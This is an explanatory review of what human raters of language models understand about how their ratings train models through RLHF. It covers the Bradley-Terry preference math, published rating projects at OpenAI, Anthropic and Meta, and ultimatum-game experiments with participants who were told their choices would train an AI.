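# What human raters of language models know about training updates, and whether previews of feedback effects help

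## How a rating changes a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, after training on a vast amount of human writing. This first stage makes the model fluent, but it may still follow a question with an answer, another question or abuse. Companies therefore train it further, and one of the main methods uses people's judgements. A rater is anyone whose judgement of the model's output becomes training data, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user who presses a thumbs-up button. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model produces more of what raters preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

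The training update is the resulting change in the model's weights, and so in its behaviour. It affects far more than the answers the rater saw, because the same weights produce every answer. Rating a recipe can very slightly change the model's reply to a legal question. It is unclear how much of this raters understand, whether their beliefs about it alter their ratings, and whether previewing the likely effect would improve those ratings. Nobody seems to have put these questions directly to people who rate language models. The evidence comes instead from related work on bargaining games, simple trainable agents, annotation tools and one well-known failure of a commercial chatbot.

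Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for fitting a model's behaviour to human goals. Language models now make many of the judgements alongside people. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance between human and model judgements in the latest models as unknown.

### From a comparison to a trained model

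A rater's basic task is to choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Some interfaces also record how much better it is, on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Lambert reports that Anthropic did this with the eight-point scale in its early work. Even if both outputs are wrong, training still favours the less bad one.

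*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard routine, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons). The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score for any answer to any prompt. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers without any rater judging them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

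To get from choices to scores, the training algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for how people supposedly choose between two outputs. The most common one goes back to two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable, which amounts to reducing this loss:

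loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model already scored the chosen answer well above the other, and large when it scored the other answer higher. Lambert points out in deriving the formula that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

When the language model itself trains on these scores, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for text of the kind it was built on. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out:

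new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The same equation can be solved for the score, which equals β × log(new probability / old probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Each step of their method, DPO, raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, more strongly when the model had the pair in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run, but little changes for the rater, because the rater's choice enters through the same formula.

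### One comparison, worked through

Take a toy reward model that scores an answer on two features only:

r = w1 × correctness + w2 × length

Correctness is 1 or 0, and length is in hundreds of words. Both weights start at zero, so every answer scores zero and the formula gives each answer in a pair an even chance of being preferred. A rater compares a correct 300-word answer with a wrong 100-word answer and prefers the correct one.

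The two answers differ by 1 in correctness and by 2 in length. A gradient step is the small adjustment to the weights that reduces the loss fastest. It moves each weight by the learning rate, times the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, times the difference in that weight's feature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the correctness weight moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the length weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10.

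| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 words (chosen) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, 100 words (rejected) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, 400 words (nobody rated it) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correct, 100 words (nobody rated it) | 0 | 0.15 |

The reward model now scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one because the update rewarded length more than correctness, even though the rater judged correctness. If these unrated answers reply to the same prompt, the starting model was equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1, then the ideal trained model writes the long wrong one about twelve times as often, since the reward difference is 0.25 and exp(0.25 / 0.1) is roughly 12.

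The rater was right to choose the correct answer, but that answer was also longer, and a single comparison can't show which quality explains the choice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) claims to be the first systematic study of this problem, in which a learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what people were judging.

Real raters complicate this further, because their judgements of quality seem to be mixed with a liking for length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated what they wanted from an AI and then scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. The opening survey asked about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, but not length. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with scores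 of any feature they measured, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. These are associations, and longer answers may really contain more facts. But a rater who sincerely reports caring about factuality may still give scores that depend heavily on length.

### What the rater could know

Someone in the toy rater's position could be ignorant of several distinct things. A person's beliefs about how ratings change the system are usually called their mental model.

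The most basic thing a rater might not know is that the ratings train anything. A rater who thinks the task is a survey or a quality check has no reason to wonder what else differs between two answers. What people are told varies by company and contract. When OpenAI was building InstructGPT, customers who used its models through the Playground, a web page for trying them out, saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could use their data to train further models.

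Developers pool the ratings of many people, so the effect of one rating depends on the others, which even a rater who knows about training may not realize. Suppose a second rater sees a correct answer of 100 words and a wrong one of 300, and also prefers the correct one. Starting from the weights after the first rater's choice, the same arithmetic gives about 0.10 for correctness and −0.01 for length. The preference for length is gone, which neither rater could have foreseen from their own screen. Pooling also means that a rater with unusual taste gets outvoted. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When they trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so most of what the scores captured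 was common to the contractors.

Generalisation, the effect of a rating on outputs other than the rated ones, is the hardest thing to guess. If anything, the toy example understates the difficulty. Its result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If length is measured in thousands of words instead of hundreds, the same comparison at the same learning rate yields weights of 0.05 and 0.01, and the short correct answer then scores 0.051 and the long wrong one 0.004. This reverses the ranking, though the rater did the same thing. A real reward model has no hand-picked features or units, but some properties of a text are more prominent than others in its internal representations, which raters can't see.

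Some reward models favour long answers and others penalise them, so a rater who has heard that these systems reward length may be wrong about a particular one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, giving each a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and the same correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. An older model usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data against verbosity, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

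Generalisation can also be welcome. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although its training data were over 96% English and contained few examples of either.

Finally, a rater could be right or wrong about what the trained model will be able to do. The toy reward gives points for both correctness and length. A language model can lengthen any answer, but it can give a correct one only where it has the knowledge, so on a question beyond its abilities it can raise its reward only through length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions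 fell. Without the length penalty, neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared. A rater who expects the future model to know more has a different reason for choosing the careful or the bold answer than a rater who expects it to know the same things but answer in a new style. Such expectations can be judged by their calibration, meaning how well a person's stated confidence matches how often the person is right.

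### Notice, explanation and preview

At a minimum, a company can tell raters that their ratings train a model. The question itself can include this notice. Coyne contrasts asking whether an output is offensive with asking whether the system should be unable to produce it. The second wording discloses how the answer will be used and, in his reading, invites the rater to decide rather than report. Raters who get this notice know that their ratings train the model, but not how those ratings might affect the length of its responses.

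An explanation also describes how the algorithm uses ratings. The toy rater might be told that the algorithm compares the two answers, treats every difference between them as a reason for the rater's choice, and does the same with everyone else's choices. This is true of any pair, and it would alert an attentive rater that the algorithm can confuse length with correctness. The rater still wouldn't know how large the effect is in this particular system, or even its direction.

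A preview shows, before a rating is final, what that rating or a batch of ratings would change. In the example, it could be the last two rows of the table. For real models, a preview needs a way to find or estimate the effect, such as influence functions, which estimate mathematically how one training example alters a model. Developers have begun to build something similar for whole datasets. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a viewer that groups the comparisons by topic and lists the traits that raters' choices favour or penalise in each group.

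The toy example shows two difficulties with previews. One is that a rating never takes effect alone. Paid comparisons typically arrive in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, according to Lambert. In the example, the second rater's choice would have made a preview shown to the first rater obsolete. The other difficulty is that the rater may be unable to do anything useful with the information. After seeing the warning about long wrong answers, the first rater can still only pick one of two texts. The honest choice is still better, because picking the incorrect text would set the weights to −0.05 and −0.10, which penalises both length and correctness. A preview is more useful if the interface also lets the rater skip the pair, ask for a pair matched in length, or write a short correct answer to compare with the long one.

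### What makes a rating good

Saying that information improves ratings requires a measure of rating quality, and there are three in use that can point in different directions.

Agreement with experts is the most familiar measure. The researcher collects judgements from specialists, or from the developers themselves, and counts how often the rater matches them. On the toy comparison, the rater gets a perfect score. The measure's weakness is that experts don't agree much with each other either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on the same items in two datasets. The two groups' majority labels differ on 23.6% of items in one dataset and 30.5% in the other, though they choose opposite winners less often, on about 9%. In one of the datasets, two experts looking at the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) acknowledges that many preferences may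 have no true label.

A researcher can instead measure how well the choices fit the assumed preference model, meaning how probable they are under the formula for a given reward. This matters because the algorithm infers scores from choices by assuming that the formula holds. Raters who agree more with experts can fit the formula less well. Suppose a correct answer is worth exactly one point more than a wrong one. Bradley-Terry then predicts that people choose the correct answer 73% of the time, so a rater who errs in 27 cases out of 100 fits the formula perfectly. If a rater is always right, the choices don't fit, and the algorithm would infer a gap much larger than one point. The size of the gap affects how the language model is trained. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different language models, because training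 depends on the scores as well as their order.

The last test is the behaviour of the model trained on the ratings, which is what users eventually see. The toy rating passes the test of expert agreement but fails this one, at least until other ratings correct it. The same gap appears at the next stage, when a reward model is used to train a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) collects earlier findings that reward models that rank answers more accurately don't necessarily produce stronger language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives a rough signal at the bottom of its range, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced language models of about the same quality. Results fell sharply when the reward model had been built from a different starting point than the language model. Part of the reason for the gap may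 be that some ranking errors do more harm than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models against 13 reward models and found that accuracy measures that accounted for this harm typically predicted how much the language models improved better than the plain percentage of correctly ranked pairs did.

Ratings that look poor can also train a model well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a process for improving language models in rounds while they are in commercial use, reports training some reward models on comparisons judged by a single reviewer, including conflicting judgments. Those models still performed strongly on a test set where three reviewers had agreed unanimously. Random disagreement tends to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for longer answers does not, however well the raters agree with one another. To find out whether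 a change in instructions has produced random disagreement or a consistent bias, a researcher has to train a model on each set of ratings and compare the results, which takes far more work than checking the ratings against an answer key.

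## What paid raters are told about the use of their ratings

What a company tells its raters doesn't establish what they believe or whether they are right. Raters may guess that their ratings train a model without being told, and they may misunderstand even a careful explanation. Published accounts of rating projects are mainly evidence of what companies told raters, but they also describe how developers used the ratings, so they show what a correct belief would have been.

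The early projects are the best documented, but current practice may differ. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

### OpenAI's instructions

OpenAI recruited its InstructGPT raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It screened candidates partly on how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues thank the raters by name in their paper. With this much contact, many raters probably learned that they were helping to train a model, but that is a guess about what they heard in conversation, and the instructions OpenAI published neither confirm it nor rule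 it out.

In the main printed excerpt, OpenAI asks raters to check several "text outputs" for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For borderline cases, it suggests imagining which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. It doesn't say in the excerpt where the outputs came from or how it will use the ratings. In separate instructions for rating toxicity, OpenAI does tell raters that the purpose is to evaluate how good its models are at producing non-toxic text. Both documents are from the final evaluation, in which OpenAI used the ratings to measure its models, not to train them. OpenAI may have told raters more, or less, when it collected the training data.

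OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. A rater who knew this and tried to serve that aim during training would have broken the instructions. It isn't obvious whether following the instructions or serving the aim would have produced the better model, since OpenAI was still working out when a model should refuse a request and feared that it might learn to refuse harmless ones too.

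Early in the project, OpenAI also asked raters to consider consequences by judging whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues report dropping the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. Raters couldn't see where a prompt or answer would appear. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Predicting how a rating will affect a model is probably harder than predicting how a text will affect its readers, because a rater can at least imagine a reader.

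*WebGPT* (2021) describes another OpenAI project, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. OpenAI gave its 56 contractors a video and a detailed instruction document. In each comparison, which took about ten minutes, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, compared the answers on several points and gave an overall rating.

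OpenAI had the contractors judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and didn't require them to research whether it was true. When a reliable source is wrong, a rater who follows this rule favours the answer that repeats the error. A contractor who believed that the ratings taught the model to be accurate would have been right in most cases, but not when the source was wrong.

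For one evaluation, which compared the model's answers with answers from an existing dataset, OpenAI used much shorter instructions and published them in full. The instructions do not indicate that a machine wrote any of the answers. This omission is easy to justify, because people who know that one of two answers comes from a machine may judge it differently. The justification is much weaker when the ratings are used as training data and both answers come from a model.

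### What training used and what it discarded

Raters on these projects recorded far more information than the training algorithm received. The third project compared here is Anthropic's early one, in which people chatted with a model and chose between its replies.

| Project | What raters recorded | What trained the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | A quality score for each output, answers to yes-or-no questions about its content, and a ranking in which OpenAI encouraged ties | The ranking, without the ties |
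| WebGPT | Trustworthiness of references, support for each claim, ratings on several points, and an overall rating in five steps | Only the direction of the overall rating, with a tie counted as an even chance |
| Anthropic | A choice between two replies, with its strength | The choice, unless its strength was the weakest available |

When WebGPT contractors marked unsupported claims, the marks affected the model only by influencing the contractors' overall ratings. A contractor who spent ten minutes on this step could reasonably have assumed that it directly taught the model which claims lacked support. OpenAI also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other information contractors provided, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps may still have helped contractors choose their overall ratings more carefully.

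The treatment of ties shows how much a rater would need to know to predict the effect of an answer. Suppose a reward model already scores long answers two points above short ones, so that it gives the long answer in a pair an 88% chance of being preferred. A rater who finds the two equally good marks a tie. In the InstructGPT project this had no effect, because OpenAI removed ties before training. In the WebGPT project the tie entered the loss as half a vote for each answer:

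loss = −½ log sigmoid(gap) − ½ log sigmoid(−gap)

This loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is zero. Training pushes the gap towards zero with a strength proportional to the difference between the predicted chance and one half, here 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. If the rater had chosen the short answer, the strength would have been 0.88. So a tie corrected the reward model's preference for length a little under half as strongly as a definite choice did in one project, and not at all in the other. The same company ran both projects within a few months, and raters could not have learned of the difference from clicking "equally good".

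Raters could also underestimate their own influence, because a few people produced much of the data. Five contractors produced about half of the data for WebGPT, an average of about 10% each, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons, so usually nobody else could outvote them on the same pair. If a prolific rater had liked bullet points, the reward model might well have learned to score responses with bullet points higher.

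### Raters who met the retrained model

Most of the outputs that InstructGPT raters compared came from models trained only to imitate human examples, and a smaller share came from models already trained on ratings. Anthropic gave its raters retrained models much more often. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes retraining the models roughly once a week for about five weeks and giving raters each new version. The raters chose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one.

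The workers therefore used models that earlier ratings had changed, but they could learn little from this about the effects of their own ratings. The two replies could come from the same model or from different ones. In the last phase, Anthropic often ran several retrained models at once and varied the mixture of training data. A worker who noticed an improvement couldn't have known whether it came from their own choices, other people's choices or a change in the data mixture, let alone which particular choice had caused it.

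Workers did notice that one system was slower, and when they told Anthropic, it raised their pay to make up for the delay. This system, which Anthropic used for part of the project, generated many candidate replies, most often 16, and used a reward model to select among them. But workers could not learn from the delay how their choices affected what the model wrote.

Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. It otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Training on such choices presumably favours links whether or not they work. A warning about this might have persuaded some workers to check the links before choosing, though it would also have slowed them down.

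Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 74% agreement between OpenAI's researchers and contractors in the WebGPT project. The tasks, raters and screening all differed, so the gap can't be confidently attributed to OpenAI's detailed instructions. OpenAI also gave half credit when only one of the two judges called a pair equal.

A second Anthropic task could have misled workers who knew a little about training. Anthropic asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies and then choose the *more* harmful of the two. To train a harmless assistant on this data, the developer has to treat the chosen reply as the worse one. A worker who had learned that models usually produce more of what raters choose would have concluded that the task was making the model dangerous. Some might have picked the milder reply to protect future users, which would have trained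 the model toward the more harmful one. Telling workers only that their ratings train the model, without explaining that Anthropic reversed the choice, could therefore do harm.

Anthropic later regretted this design for another reason. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, conversations in this data mostly got worse, while those in the helpfulness data got better. The researchers believed this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have people choose the better reply in both tasks. That would also make it easier for workers to guess the effect of a choice.

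Meta repeated the weekly cycle on a larger scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, taking the answers from successively better models. Over time, raters judged many more pairs almost equal or impossible to decide, and expressed strong preferences less often. Meta attributed this to the improved models, which more often gave raters two good answers to compare. That is plausible, but Meta was also adding raters throughout, and the new raters may have used the scale differently.

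All this training made the individual rater's task harder. A rater might take that as a sign that the ratings were working, or might think they were just getting tired. Even a rater who drew the first conclusion would know only that the models had improved overall, not which of the rater's preferences they had learned or whether some of the improvement was only a more convincing style.

### Recent practice

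*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's raters could now edit the answer they had chosen to improve it further. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Editing lets a rater avoid the problem in the toy example, where a vote for a correct answer was also a vote for a long one. If the rater cuts the 300-word answer to 100 words without introducing a mistake, the edited and original versions differ only in length, so that comparison counts against length alone. The rater doesn't need to understand generalisation for this to work and can simply remove what they dislike.

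Meta also describes checking the ratings and giving annotators "systematic, actionable feedback". This feedback can teach raters to meet the developer's standard, but it may not cover how ratings affect the model, and a rater could become very good at applying a guideline without learning this. The effects of a rating also lasted longer than a rater might expect. In every round, Meta trained the reward model on all available preference data but used only the latest batches to train the language model with DPO. An old rating could therefore keep influencing the reward model after Meta had replaced the language model whose answers the rater had judged.

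Many developers now buy ratings from data companies, which puts another firm between them and the rater. The two firms agree on the instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Standard contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the results. Some data companies have also advertised customers they never worked with, so a data company's advertising doesn't reliably show whose model a rater is helping to train.

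Some ratings are never used to train a model. Lambert describes the first weeks of a contract as calibration, and expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. A rater who believes that this week's work will change a chatbot may be wrong, and the developer may not know either until it has tried training on the batch. An honest notice would therefore have to be vague, saying for instance that the ratings may train or test a model. A rater who took the work for an opinion survey would still learn from it that the work was something else.

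Language models now do some of the rating. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human ratings because collecting them is expensive and complicated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and model judgements to train reward models, gave its model judges almost the same guideline as its human annotators. The model judges' version left out the sentences about using language models and, for judges that couldn't browse, those about web search. Each model judge also saw up to eight other pairs from a trusted set, with notes on what a good answer to each required.

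Developers may see little reason to explain training to raters if a guideline is enough for a program to do the same job. But people who label the trusted set might reasonably take more time over it if they were told that they have more influence than people who label an ordinary batch. The pairs in the trusted set guide the model's judgements of other pairs, so a mistake there can spread to many more labels before any reward model trains on them.

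### What developers and researchers have asked raters

OpenAI surveyed raters on its InstructGPT and WebGPT projects, mainly about job satisfaction. Nineteen of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors replied, and all of them agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The other four statements covered enjoyment, repetitiveness, fair pay and whether they were glad to have done the work. WebGPT contractors received the same five statements, plus open questions about better tools and any shortcuts they had found. Neither survey included a question about what happens to the ratings, so the replies show that raters felt they understood the task but not whether they understood the effect of their ratings.

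Each project could easily have found out more about what its raters knew, because it had the facts needed to check their answers. OpenAI could have asked WebGPT contractors whether their marks for trustworthiness entered the training data, or InstructGPT contractors what happened to ties. Anthropic could have asked its raters whether choosing the more harmful reply made the model more harmful. Such questions would distinguish raters who know only that their ratings train a model from those who also know how. Asking raters how sure they were of each answer would also measure their calibration.

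*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to asking annotators about their own role. The researchers recruited 30 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and asked them to rate the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a job and one for skincare products. Participants first described parts of their identity and how these had affected their lives. After rating the texts, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to a part of their identity and explained the link. The task took 32 minutes on average. Five participants then gave interviews of about an hour.

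Many participants said they based their ratings on experience, such as discrimination they had faced, while others imagined themselves in the position of people unlike them. Several pointed out things they couldn't know, for example about disability. One rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English would exclude fluent bilingual applicants. A developer that collected only her first rating would have trained on a judgement she came to doubt.

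Two interviewees made remarks about how their answers would be used. One woman was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she was assured that Prolific wouldn't pass on her data. Another highlighted a passage she approved of but didn't write that she approved, because she thought this was obvious from the text. She seems to have assumed a reader with ordinary common sense. A researcher might well infer her approval, but a training algorithm would receive a highlighted passage with no judgement attached. This is one remark by one person, who may simply have been saving time, but evidence of what annotators assume about who or what uses their annotations is rare.

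The study can't show how well annotators understand training, because the interviewers didn't ask what happens to ratings. They asked what participants had expected of the task, how they felt during it and whether it would change their future work. Participants judged fixed texts full of deliberate cues about fairness, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two answers from a model. Everyone received the prompts to reflect, so there was no comparison group to show whether reflection improved the ratings. When reflecting, some participants found it upsetting to revisit bad memories or awkward to acknowledge their advantages. Others wrote only a word or two, and Arzberger and colleagues think they may have chosen to hold back.

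Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content. Much less covers people who compare answers, although the same vendors may move workers between the two tasks.

### What preference datasets record about raters

Outside researchers probably can't learn much about what raters believed from the ratings themselves. The datasets available to them typically contain the prompts, the answers and the choices. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets also often include timestamps and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but usually nothing about workload, breaks or what the rater had seen earlier. OpenAI's public release of 19,578 WebGPT comparisons includes the question, the quoted sources, both answers and a score for each. It has no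 field for the rater, so an outsider can't tell which comparisons came from the five people who did about half of the work.

Arzberger and colleagues name four datasets, among them PRISM and DICES, that include information about their raters, such as age, gender and nationality. These details can help explain disagreements about what is offensive or fair, but they're a poor substitute for asking raters what they think their ratings do.

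The omission can affect the reward model as well as later research. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a rater's condition while working, such as stress, may alter the ratings, and they write the usual formula with an extra term for it:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

They have no new data and present this as a hypothesis. The formula also works if s stands for what the rater believes about training. Suppose half of the raters on a project think they're testing a finished model and have no preference between a bold answer and a cautious one. The other half think they're training a future model and prefer the cautious answer by one point. The first half choose the cautious answer 50% of the time and the second half 73%, or about 62% overall. A reward model fitted to these choices learns a gap of about 0.47 points between the two answers, which doesn't match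 either group's preference.

More ratings from the same mixture of raters would only make the 0.47 more precise. A shared belief about training doesn't average out, just as a shared preference for longer responses doesn't. Everyone on a project reads the same instructions, and if these don't explain how ratings are used, raters may make the same guess. A developer that recorded each rater's belief alongside their choice could estimate the two gaps separately, then decide which group's ratings to train on.

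## Bargaining experiments in which people knew they were training an AI

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's beliefs about training alter their choices in bargaining games. They tell one randomly selected group that its choices will train an AI, tell the other group nothing about training, and compare what the two groups do. The comparison can show whether being told changed people's choices, which the records of rating projects can't.

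### Paying to teach fairness

Most of these experiments use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of ten. But people often reject offers below 40% of the total, though they accept nearly all fair ones, according to the background in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. A prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer. The game suits research on AI training because rejecting an offer costs the responder money, so researchers can test whether people will give up money to teach a machine something.

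For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people on Prolific and excluded four who had seen both versions of the experiment. Each person played 24 rounds as responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair and the rest as fair.

All the players knew there would be a follow-up session within a few weeks. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in that session, but didn't say what the AI would learn. In every round, these players also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was being used to train AI. The other 103 players, the control group, saw neither.

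The training group rejected more of the unfair offers. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, repeated the comparison and added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. The paper graphs acceptance rates without giving percentages, so the differences in the table are rough estimates from the reported t-values and group sizes. A difference of 1 would be one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' acceptance rates vary.

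| Group told about training | Extra rejection of unfair offers, against control | Extra rejection of fair offers, against control |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 0.36 | No clear difference |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, others would meet the AI | 0.69 | 0.29 |

These differences are moderate, so many people in the training groups must have behaved much like people in the control group. The first two rows describe the same treatment, but the effect was much larger in the second experiment, so the direction of the treatment's effect is better established than its size. The result for fair offers probably comes from offers of $4, which the researchers classed as fair although the proposer keeps $6. In the second experiment, people who thought they were training an AI accepted $4 offers less often, but acceptance of $5 and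 $6 offers didn't differ between groups.

The players gave up very little money. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the player had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked and nothing otherwise. If each amount appeared equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer lost five cents on average over the whole session. A Washington University in St. Louis article about the team's later work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, says that fairness could cost players "a few bucks", but in the 2023 experiments only the on-screen amounts were that large. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might not make the same sacrifice when more money is at stake.

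Self-interest could explain the first experiment. The follow-up session paid 15% instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn a participant another 45 cents in a paid round. Self-interest explains the second experiment less well, because people rejected unfair offers at about the same rate when only others would meet the AI. They might still have hoped that other participants would do the same for them, since they also expected to come back. The researchers suggest testing this with people who play only once.

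The webcam picture is a harder problem, because people often behave better when they feel watched and the control group saw no camera. The players may have rejected low offers partly because the picture kept making them feel watched, whatever they believed about training.

### After the training had stopped

The team's later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour.

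The researchers take this as evidence of habit. People may also have decided during the training task what they thought a decent offer was, and seen no reason to change their minds in the second session. Some may just have wanted to be consistent. These explanations predict different behavior on a new task, because a habit of rejecting $2 offers shouldn't transfer to judging chatbot answers, but a considered view about fairness might.

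If something similar happens with raters, a company can't undo the effect of a notice by withdrawing it. A rater who had spent weeks choosing answers for their effect on a future model might keep doing so when the developer only wanted to measure the current one, as OpenAI did in its final evaluation of InstructGPT. Researchers comparing informed and uninformed raters would also need to use different people for each condition, or at least have everyone do the uninformed task first.

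### Intuition or a plan

A player who rejects a $2 offer might be trying to train the proposer, or might just dislike the offer. Both motives lead to the same choice, so the experiments described so far can't separate them. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and quotes Kool as saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

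*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the motives by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants again decided whether to accept offers, but those in the training groups were now teaching an AI that would respond to proposals in a follow-up session, made either by the participants themselves or by other people. Participants who would later make proposals to the AI could earn more by accepting low offers. Suppose a player accepts $2 and the AI learns to do the same. The player has $2 now and can later offer the AI $2 and keep $8. If the player instead teaches the AI to refuse anything under $4, they give up the $2 and can later keep at most $6.

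People rejected the unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. This fits the evidence, but other explanations are possible. A person could think carefully, see that a compliant AI would be profitable, and still not want to create one. Or they could have tried to plan but failed to see how the AI would apply what it had learned once the roles changed, in which case an explanation or a preview might have changed their choices. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to ask people what they expected the AI to do.

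### Who reads the notice

People can also ignore a notice. Treiman, Ho and Kool (*Opting In?*, 2026, listed as submitted by their CDM Lab) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI for future participants, and let them read how it would do so. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who hadn't heard about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

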